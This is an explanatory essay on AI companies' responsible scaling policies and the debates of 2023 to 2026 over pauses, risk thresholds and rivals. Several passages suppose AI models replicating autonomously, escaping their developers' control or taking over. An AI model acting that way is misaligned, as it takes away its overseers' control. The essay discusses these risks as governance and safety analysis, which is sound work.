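|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk to accept | Any likelihood, so nobody can argue that a model which passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of risks and comparison with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those from abilities that combine |
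| Response | Treatment of each risk | A level that the safeguards must bring the risk below |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people exposed to the risk, before they are exposed |

Campos illustrated the first gap with Anthropic's policy, which sorts models into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more danger and stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand, and he found one in a hundred alarming. If such a model did escape, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been very unlucky.

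ARC Evals suggested one possible limit: a model that could help most people with a life-sciences degree do as well at bioweapons development as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why it had chosen "most people". If a model could help 10% of graduates reach that level, the result might be fine or catastrophic, and it's impossible to tell which without a stated level of risk.

His concern about the search for risks came from nuclear accidents. At Chernobyl, he noted, engineers hadn't thought the accident was possible. An RSP tests for dangers its drafters have thought of, so a developer could pass every test in its policy and still be surprised. In the invented example, such surprises would lower the share of dangerous models that tests catch, and the developer couldn't know by how much.

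Campos also described risk management as placing the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the risk is low enough. An unknown risk counts as a failure. Under an RSP, by contrast, a developer may continue until a test shows danger, so in practice the people who fear a danger must produce the evidence. Suppose a model fails to build a bioweapon in tests, but its developer can't say how likely a clever user is to get further with it. The developer could proceed with caution under ARC Evals' rule but not under Campos's.

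He thought the escape clause was worse still, and called it the white knight clause. Every company, he argued, thinks it is one of the good ones. The duty to justify the decision to state authorities didn't reassure him, because a government alert enough to object would presumably have acted already. (He also accused ARC Evals and Anthropic of misleading policymakers, which is a separate charge from the claim that the method is unsound.)

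Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a year. Their answers were several times above 1%, and as high as 5% given the tests available then. These figures are weak evidence, since he chose people around him and didn't publish how he asked. But he proposed a better version, in which an independent body would choose a panel with a range of views and no conflicts of interest. The panel would publish its method and estimate, for example, the yearly chance that China or Russia steals the model and what might follow.

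### Replies to the objection

Hubinger replied to Campos within hours and agreed that current RSPs were insufficient. He thought they disagreed about whether adopting an incomplete policy now makes stronger rules easier or harder to pass later. He thought it would make them easier, because new chances to legislate would keep arriving as AI became more important to the economy, and governments could tighten the rules they already had. He took Campos to be assuming that AI would advance too quickly for anyone to revise the rules.

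Campos had anticipated the promise that a first version would improve, and asked for an example of any industry whose safety rules had become substantially stronger within five years. Aviation had taken decades and repeated crashes. If supporters of RSPs were counting on accidents to push the standards up, or on slow progress in AI, he wrote, they should say so. Hubinger's reply gave a reason to expect opportunities to strengthen the rules, but no such example. The research he cited on presidents is about politicians who win votes in a legislature, and tells us little about companies that tighten their own rules.

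Others have proposed more sensitive tests to address the worry about missed dangers. A developer can design its tests to trigger a pause well below the level of capability it fears, which leaves a safety margin. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

The demand for numbers is hard to meet for language models. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage in a reactor partly by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has a similar list of parts for a language model. Campos answered that nuclear experts in the 1970s also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened, and that doing so made the industry more careful. He also acknowledged that risk experts in other industries, such as medical devices, consider the standard he used, ISO 31000, and its AI counterpart extremely weak. METR later moved some way towards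 his position when it included an example of acceptable risk in its March 2024 protocol.

### When one failed test stops several companies

Neither Hubinger's essay nor Campos's criticism gives a company a way to stop its rivals in the meantime. Coordinated pausing, a scheme published in 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to do this. A commenter on *Response to Coordinated Pausing* summarised how it works. Developers or outside testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and deployment, restricts access to similar models and delays related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. Everyone then studies the dangerous abilities and adds safeguards, and work resumes once adequate safety thresholds are met.

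Schuett compared coordinated pausing with the March letter in an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). The letter asked for a single six-month pause, whereas his scheme would start a pause only after a failed test, end it when the problem was solved, and perhaps lead to many pauses. He wasn't sure the letter's version was desirable. Coordinated pausing is a conditional pause that also applies to companies whose own tests found nothing.

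This matters in the example with three companies, where separate RSPs left a risk of about 12.5%. Suppose that all three must stop as soon as one of them finds the danger, and that each still obeys 90% of the time. With independent tests, at least one company will catch the danger in more than 99% of cases, and the risk falls to about 5.5%. But if all three use the same tests and miss the same things, the risk is about 8.3% with or without the scheme, because no company's test catches a danger that the others miss.

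Alaga and Schuett described four ways to set up the scheme. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and give it the power to require a pause, or obey a law. According to the summary, they preferred the shared auditor and the law. Schuett told Marketplace that he wasn't particularly excited about purely voluntary versions and that governments should probably enforce the requirement at some point. He thought the main obstacle was the shortage of reliable tests, which only a few dozen people knew how to run. Another obstacle was antitrust law, since an agreement between competitors to stop working would probably be illegal.

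The main post in *Response to Coordinated Pausing* was sympathetic, but its writer doubted that a shared auditor would work. Auditing is profitable, so more auditors would enter the market, and companies would look for one respectable enough to convince outsiders but lenient enough to let them continue. An auditor that ordered a pause might also face a lawsuit from its client over lost profits. Someone would have to define how similar two models must be before a failure in one stops work on the other, which the writer thought was probably the largest bottleneck after the tests themselves. A company could also sell a dangerous model privately to a few clients without the public or its rivals finding out.

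The commenter who summarised the scheme had a different objection, which was that stopping the release of a dangerous model made sense, but it wasn't clear what harm further training would do if nobody was using the model. ARC Evals' bioweapon example addresses this, since someone can steal a model that its developer has never released. The commenter also mentioned a risk that Alaga and Schuett had acknowledged. Researchers could keep finding better methods during a pause and apply them all at once when it ended, so that abilities would jump instead of growing gradually.

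### The argument in early 2025

At the start of 2025, a reviewer returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* and found it mostly reasonable, with one large exception. The reviewer doubted that voluntary commitments would make a company pause on its own until it had achieved a broadly reasonable level of safety. In the reviewer's opinion, the title's claim was wrong for voluntary RSPs but could be roughly right for RSPs imposed by government regulation, ideally international.

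By then the reviewer also thought company RSPs were less likely to lead to law. If powerful AI arrived soon, the reviewer thought 80% of companies were unlikely to have reasonable RSPs in time, since even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4. Even if they did, American politics might not turn the policies into lasting law. The European Union's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer doubted that it would last, because the EU has limited leverage over technology companies.

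Hubinger answered that he had emphasised regulation as strongly as he could, since it was the second step of his plan. The reviewer agreed that the plan included regulation, but thought the title implied a conclusion that didn't follow without it. The reviewer still considered purely voluntary RSPs useful, at least when a company is open about the circumstances in which it would go ahead without having made its models reasonably safe.

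## What endorsers and pause advocates said in 2023

Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky helped ARC Evals with its proposal. In late October 2023, both wrote that a well-enforced global pause would be safer than RSPs, but they still supported RSPs. Some pause advocates thought this was dishonest. Others believed them but worried that politicians would hear only the support for RSPs.

People's statements are decent evidence of what they think, particularly when speaking could hurt them, but poor evidence of whether RSPs work, since as of October 2023 no company had yet had to stop under one.

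### Christiano's reasons

Christiano thought AI developers lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman models without considerable risk, and lacked the security even to train them safely. Unless safeguards improved, he wrote, developers would eventually have to pause. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once. But he judged the risk in 2023 low enough that a company or country could justify continuing if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to growing danger.

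He was wary of a pause that only some countries joined, and wasn't sure it would reduce risk. If Western companies stopped large training runs while factories kept making better chips, developers could later use the extra hardware to catch up quickly, and in the meantime the work might move to countries with laxer rules.

But he wanted governments to act immediately. A government that shared his view of the risk could require extra safeguards before anyone trained a model larger than the existing ones, some of which, such as much better security, might take a long time to build. Or it could limit how fast the effective computation used in training grows. Under the first rule, developers would have to stay at their current scale even if no test had found a danger. That is closer to the March letter than to an RSP.

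He expected RSPs to make such rules easier to pass, because they would show governments what companies already did and make serious precautions seem normal. He said he wasn't an expert on this, but that people with more policy experience, whom he didn't name, seemed broadly to agree.

Christiano had a stake in the proposal itself, and he opened by saying that he had been refining the idea and advocating for it. He also put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold in Anthropic's policy would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. That threshold includes tests for autonomous replication. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a review of the policy by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying it developed those tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. Christiano's estimate therefore deserves less weight than one from someone uninvolved in the tests,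 though he also listed faults and called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary".

### Karnofsky's reasons

Three days after Christiano, Karnofsky published his own views because people had told him it would help to say outright whether he favoured a pause. He began by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

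He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon on their present path. He thought there was a serious chance, above 10%, that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for anyone to have adequate safeguards ready. If everyone shared his views, governments worldwide would halt work on making general AI systems more capable, production of more of the chips that such work needs most, and research on algorithms that would contribute to it. Development would resume when it could go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before the next danger. He thought the right time to spend paused, or moving in small steps between pauses, might be decades, compared with the six months the March letter had asked for.

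He doubted that campaigning for this would achieve it. It might instead lead to a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and tools and to buy more chips. If the ban then lapsed, perhaps because people decided its supporters had raised a false alarm, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban. Weakly enforced rules might drive cautious people out of the field and leave it to less cautious people.

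Even so, he didn't oppose every partial pause. He thought an American law against training runs beyond the current scale, lasting until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk, would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if other countries did nothing and chip production continued. He thought executive orders would be bad if they were patchily enforced and the next president would probably overturn them. He had little confidence in either judgement and no settled view on which policy he should campaign for. He added that if many more people agreed with him, he didn't want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening".

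RSPs, in contrast, seemed to him a "robustly good compromise". Like ARC Evals, he thought people who doubted the danger could still agree that certain test results would justify a pause. He expected the same of people who cared most about keeping the United States ahead. Once these groups had agreed on some conditions, advocates could argue for more.

A global pause would probably have hurt his family's finances, so his statement that he would choose one runs against his interest and is more believable for it. It is only somewhat more believable, because he didn't expect the pause to happen, and supporting a policy that isn't going to happen costs little. His support for RSPs suited Anthropic, which had published one five weeks earlier. His arguments could still be right, but the fact that he endorsed RSPs adds little to them. (He later went to work at Anthropic.)

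Evan Hubinger, who had disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, took a similar position. Before joining the company he had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders were among the firmest supporters of a halt. In late October he wrote that if he had a magic button to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) for 50 years, he would press it.

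### The accusation of lying

Hubinger was replying to an accusation. On 24 October, the day Christiano's essay appeared, Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, wrote that many AI safety researchers endorsed RSPs far more loudly than they admitted their private belief that AI progress should stop. (This is the essay that attacked the phrase "pragmatic middle ground". Gabriel Alfour signed one copy as Gabe.)

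Leahy and Alfour said they kept hearing in private that stopping would be best but isn't feasible, so one should advocate something that is. According to this argument, anyone who asks for too much will lose credibility on the feasible proposal, so one should be tactical without saying anything false. Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought the tactic was self-defeating. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and they blamed this on researchers who agreed in private but didn't say so publicly.

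Leahy and Gabe invited people to prove them wrong by writing publicly that a saner world would stop, and complained that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's. After they posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that Christiano had published his views there that same day. Christiano said he had written his essay the week before because several people had asked for it, and that he had never hidden his views on the dangers or on the advantages of going more slowly. There was independent evidence that he had been open about the dangers. Control AI, a group campaigning against RSPs, had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London playing a video in which he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover.

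Leahy and Alfour wanted researchers to say that development should stop, which goes further than admitting danger. Hubinger separated the two. He thought people had been fairly open about the danger, and noted that the heads of the leading companies had signed a public statement about it. He didn't think researchers should call for a general pause, because he didn't think it would be good policy. He compared the situation to climate change, where he thought scientists helped by saying the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm.

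In the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre gave the accusation some support but disputed its framing. While evaluating a grant, he had talked to a number of people in or near AI policy jobs. He thought many of them argued for regulation by talking about AI-assisted bioweapons, which they did fear. They feared an AI takeover more, but left it out because they expected that mentioning it would hurt their credibility. They also worried that if amateurs presented a good policy badly to congressional staff, the staff might associate it with amateurs and dismiss it when a serious group proposed it six months later. Tyre thought this led people to discourage one another from stating their full views.

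He called leaving things out normal politics and used the word "lie" only for a misleading answer to a direct question. He stressed that he was far from the work and that the people he criticised might be right about what would discredit them. His account is about AI policy staff in general, so it shows that the habit probably existed, but not that people who endorsed RSPs had it.

Oliver Habryka cited Jason Matheny's testimony at a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, about the risk from AGI, including various catastrophic projections. The question wasn't about RSPs. Matheny said he didn't know and recommended audits and controls on computing power. Habryka didn't think this reflected Matheny's real beliefs. Another commenter first defended the answer as a reply to a question about timing, but after a third commenter checked the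 recording, he agreed that Matheny seemed to have avoided the subject of risk on purpose.

The main reply to Leahy and Alfour was that advocating a second-best policy isn't lying. One reader gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is honest unless the person conceals the preference for $20. By that standard, Christiano and Karnofsky were honest once they had published their essays. But people had to ask both of them for their positions, which suggests that those positions hadn't been very clear before.

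Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups the essay attacked, thought it attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them. Leahy and Alfour had written that without a stop there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die, and that many researchers privately agreed. Greenblatt replied that many of those researchers thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%. He himself thought well-implemented RSPs, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. He also doubted that halting training runs would help much if work on chips and algorithms continued. He thought an adequate pause would mean asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down.

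Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to sign, and worried that the essay would make genuine disagreement look like dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour wrote "many" without giving a count, and neither their conversations nor Tyre's were a sample of the field from which to estimate one. A useful survey would need to ask safety researchers separately about an immediate pause and a conditional one, and say which activities each would cover. Two readers of Karnofsky's essay discussed support among the general public, not researchers. One pointed to polls in which the public seemed fairly supportive of a strongly enforced global pause. The other doubted the support would last if the pause included hardware, because of the lost jobs and the damage to the stock market.

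The critics also had ties. Eric Neyman, who said that he worked for Christiano at ARC and that Christiano hadn't asked him to comment, objected that Control AI's campaign was anonymous. Peter Barnett then noticed that the group's website, which had not named a director on 18 October, now named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture. Leahy and Alfour's essay doesn't mention the campaign, and readers had to find Leahy's link to Control AI in the comments, whereas Karnofsky and Hubinger disclosed their ties to Anthropic in their opening lines.

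### Real policies and ideal ones

Other critics accepted that RSP supporters were sincere but questioned which RSPs they were defending. A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* feared "motte-and-bailey dynamics", in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious one afterward. Supporters might describe what a very good RSP could do, and policymakers might then assume the companies' actual policies did the same.

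| | A good RSP, according to the commenter | What the commenter saw in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Named tests for named dangerous abilities | A young science, with testers still exploring what models can do |
| If a test shows danger | Scaling stops until the model reaches a stated score on another test | General promises to improve security and safety |
| Safeguards | Specific methods, with reasons to expect them to work | For the most dangerous models, a plan to work it out later |
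| Rivals | Some way to handle companies with weak policies or none | Permission to break the commitment if a reckless rival might win |

Another participant replied that Anthropic and ARC Evals hadn't written the policy in the middle column because nobody knew how to. The commenter guessed that one or two weeks and a few advisers would be enough to draft better commitments than Anthropic's, but admitted that Anthropic might reject them as too costly.

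Hubinger answered that he had deliberately described how things could go well, because people need a clear picture of success to work towards it. He said he did not believe RSPs were enough on their own. His answer describes his essay fairly, but the commenter was worried about readers in government who might never see the essay's qualifications.

Habryka had noticed the same problem. He thought the one real RSP, Anthropic's, was "getting conflated a bunch" with the ideal one that some people at ARC Evals had in mind. He also doubted that Anthropic's policy contained a real condition for stopping. The company had to put security measures in place before scaling past a certain level, and Habryka thought it was confident that it could do so. A defender of the policy replied that conditional pauses are meant to work this way, because they reward a company for preparing its safeguards early.

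Both could be right, in which case the policy would improve Anthropic's security without ever producing a pause. The commenter who had raised the motte-and-bailey problem thought it would be misleading to present such a policy to outsiders as a commitment to pause. But a prediction market at the time gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would cause it to pause for at least a month, which made the commenter somewhat less sure that the commitments were empty.

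Anthropic's own message changed during that month. On a podcast on 6 October, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, expressed some sympathy for people who wanted to pause but called their position extreme and said it "doesn't make much sense to me". At the Bletchley summit on 1 November, he told governments that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Mowshowitz welcomed the summit speech and wanted the policy itself to include the same statement. He thought an RSP could do more harm than good if its publisher also called pause advocates unreasonable, because governments might conclude that the companies had already done the reasonable thing.

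### An F and 82%

Before the AI Safety Summit, the UK government asked seven leading companies to publish their safety policies, expecting this to make their practices more transparent. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI graded six of the replies and gave them all an F, though he thought some deserved "a much higher F grade than others".

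Soares believed that no developer could scale responsibly in 2023, because any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He objected that under RSPs, companies would build stronger systems by default unless certain things happened. He would have preferred them to stay where they were unless they had a stated and pressing need to go further. He also asked what would happen if the tests worked and the leading companies announced that they couldn't proceed safely, with small research groups not far behind them. He hadn't seen others discussing a plan for that, and thought governments needed one.

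Still, he thought it was good that companies were starting to name conditions for a pause, and considered this a first step towards not building such systems at all. He valued dangerous-capability evaluations mainly because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. ARC Evals had hoped for similar effects, though it thought scaling could continue in the meantime.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic did particularly well on responsible scaling, since it was the only company that had published such a policy. The difference between 82% and an F is mostly due to the question the reviewers asked. According to MIRI, they assessed whether the companies had met the government's request, not whether their policies were any good. An official who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it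 for a safety rating, which is the kind of mistake the commenter under Hubinger's essay expected governments to make.

Soares and his colleague Matthew Gray ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Meta lowest, but neither trusted the documents much. Gray thought a proper comparison would need the companies' track records. Soares wanted governments to appoint panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company, so that nobody would have to rely on the companies' assurances.

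### Compromise with whom?

In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, Siméon Campos objected to its description of RSPs as a "robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine". He didn't see how the compromise could be robust, given that RSPs had met strong opposition from people who wanted stricter measures. Another reader suggested that Karnofsky meant only people who were less worried than he was. Campos replied that Karnofsky should then have called RSPs a compromise with people who were more optimistic, which the other reader considered nitpicking.

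Campos did not consider the proposal much of a compromise because he thought it ignored everyone on one side. He wrote that, by the same method, he could call worldwide limits on computing power a good compromise with everyone who disagreed with him, and add a footnote excluding everyone less worried than he was.

Another critic questioned whether people should want a compromise. The critic wrote that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs to give up. Amodei had put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10–25%, and the critic didn't see why people exposed to that risk should compromise with him. Karnofsky answered that a policy's appeal to a wider group counts in its favour, other things being equal, but doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

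He confirmed to Campos that he had meant people who want "less caution". Given how things stood, he thought a compromise with them was the most likely to lead to progress. This makes sense as tactics, since the companies and politicians who could block an RSP were mostly on that side. He also in effect conceded Campos's point about the wording, because the people who wanted an immediate stop weren't party to the compromise. Leaving them out made RSPs harder to present as common ground, since the most worried people could publicly oppose them, and Control AI was already campaigning against RSPs in London.

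Karnofsky also responded to Campos's earlier challenge to name an industry whose safety rules had become much stronger within five years. He agreed that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but thought individual companies changed their own policies faster. He gave no examples. A company can also loosen its policy just as quickly.

### Safety-washing

Leahy and Alfour wrote that companies were using Christiano's RSPs to "safety-wash" scaling, making a dangerous activity look careful without making it much safer. A commenter on Christiano's essay agreed and accused companies of inventing their own form of risk management and then lobbying governments to adopt it. Another reader, who didn't fully share Leahy's position, explained people's distrust of the companies by pointing out that Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude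 that its latest model hadn't reached ASL-3.

The name "responsible scaling policy" added to the suspicion. Habryka thought it implied that developers could scale responsibly and that scaling was normal. A commenter under Hubinger's essay compared it to a "responsible fishing policy", which nobody would expect to end fishing. Christiano partly agreed. He saw some value in companies having to defend an explicit claim to be responsible, but thought it reasonable to object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible. He was willing to give up the name if it created a false sense of security.

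One defender of RSPs thought arguing about the companies' motives was a waste of time because outsiders can't judge them reliably. The defender thought the important question was whether a given RSP made good laws easier or harder to pass, which Hubinger and Campos had disagreed about. Karnofsky saw little danger that RSPs would make good laws harder to pass. If the public wanted strict rules, he expected legislators to treat the industry's policies as a minimum, and if it didn't, he thought even an industry standard with a conditional pause would be a large gain.

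The two sides disagreed mainly about whether asking for a stop in 2023 would bring one closer, rather than about how dangerous AI was. Soares and Leahy wanted development to stop, Hubinger would have pressed a button to stop it, and Karnofsky would have paused it worldwide. Leahy and Alfour said that people they talked to cited RSP supporters against them, while Christiano said that people who knew policy expected RSPs to help. All three were reporting private conversations with unnamed people, and none could know what those people would have thought if nobody had proposed RSPs. The policies and laws that followed are better evidence of what companies and governments took from the idea.

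## What companies and lawmakers adopted, compared with the proposal

ARC Evals hoped that several developers would adopt RSPs and that governments would then draw on them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, the general name for such documents. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that these policies had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company or legislature can copy the format and leave out the parts that might stop development.

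### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of autonomous replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to be able to protect the model's weights well enough that criminal groups would probably fail to steal them and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

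To keep a model from passing a threshold between tests, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of about six times. For example, if a test triggers at 100 units of effective computation and the model becomes dangerous at 600, a model just under the trigger, at 99 units, can reach 396 before its next test, about a third below the danger point. Better tools and fine-tuning can use up this margin without a larger training run, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months.

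If a test triggered and the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but it would first have to write new tests and get its board to approve the change. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy covers all five of ARC Evals' components, at least as far as ASL-3.

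Anthropic rewrote much of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and made smaller changes in March and May 2025. Version 2.2 (2025) lists the changes.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or after six months of better tools and fine-tuning |
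| Safety margin | Six times | No fixed figure |
| Method | Tests chosen in advance | A written case for each model that it is far enough from every threshold |
| Autonomous replication | Early signs trigger ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that leads to more testing |
| Next level | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |

Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. It had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods, and it thought the science was too immature to say how large the margin should be. It had also decided that the level of autonomy in its first policy didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. These reasons are reasonable, but each change also gave Anthropic more room for judgement and left outsiders fewer numbers to check.

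Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let training continue until a test showed a warning sign. Version 2 is stricter on this point, because Anthropic must make the case that a model is safely below the threshold, and if it can't, it must act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic expected that, for a substantial period, it might have no clear evidence of danger but still be unable to rule it out. Siméon Campos had asked for this kind of burden of proof in 2023, but he wanted an outside panel to estimate the risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the case is good enough.

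In version 2.2, Anthropic also narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that handle model weights or can request temporary access. These insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses don't justify protecting against them.

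If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, the company can use quicker measures that give the same assurance. If those aren't possible either, it must withdraw the model or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. It also must not train an equally capable or stronger model until the security is ready. Training can then resume even if the safeguards against misuse are unfinished, which matches ARC Evals' bioweapon example.

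### Rivals and the escape clause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly. In a footnote, it also refused to use other companies' language models as the baseline for measuring its own risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

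The second version has a much wider exception. If another developer passes or is about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own model would then add little to the risk. It would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. ARC Evals had wanted the advocacy for regulation to come first, but Anthropic's wording lets the company wait until it lowers the safeguards.

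How much risk one more unprotected model adds depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model already gives terrorists good instructions for a bioweapon, a second source may not help them much. But suppose each unprotected model has a 1% chance per year of escaping its developer's control, independently of the others. Two such models give a total risk of about 2%, and a third raises it to about 3%, so the third company adds almost as much risk as the first. If every company reasons that its own contribution is small, they can all drop their safeguards.

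The wider exception was easy to miss because it is in a footnote and Anthropic's list of changes omits it, though the list describes eleven other changes in version 2.0 and three later ones. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, although many people read the pause commitment as binding and Anthropic didn't correct them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which followed the company's withdrawal of its pause commitment that February, puts commitments related to competitors in their own appendix.

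### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses similar thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels."

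The two companies' wording on stopping, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), differs considerably from Anthropic's.

| Policy | Stopping development | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "We will pause training" if a new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
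| OpenAI, version 2 | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | May continue when it judges that the model poses "an acceptable level of risk" | Security can be adequate if it "match[es] or exceed[s]" that of similar models |

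OpenAI's commitment to stop is the plainest, but it applies only at the higher threshold, so it comes late. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision on deployment and can accept any remaining risk. The provision on rivals drew press attention the week OpenAI published the update, for example in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI (2025)*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic thought the new version was better organised but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally hadn't said how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

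In this passage, Google DeepMind lists examples of when a model with a dangerous ability is acceptable for further development or deployment, but doesn't promise to stop. A stop follows only if the company decides that a model doesn't qualify. One way to qualify on security is to match other companies' protection of similar models. Anthropic and OpenAI treat a careless rival as an exception they may respond to, but Google DeepMind makes rivals' security part of its ordinary standard. If the whole industry protects its model weights badly, Google DeepMind could do the same and still meet that standard.

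OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all measure at least some dangers against a world without the newest AI models. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools of 2021, Anthropic's is the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind's leaves out generative AI. A rival's dangerous model therefore doesn't make a company's own model look harmless in testing. The companies take rivals into account later, when they decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

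OpenAI's policy may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### What the twelve policies have in common

When METR first compared companies' policies, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed ones. By December 2025, METR could also include Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR counted how many policies contain each of nine elements, which roughly match the five components of ARC Evals' proposal.

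| ARC Evals' component | METR's nearest elements | Policies with the element, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| | Effort to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
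| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

The policies of the first three companies contain all nine elements. The nine newer policies are generally less complete. Six have capability thresholds, five have conditions for halting development, and four promise tests that bring out a model's full abilities.

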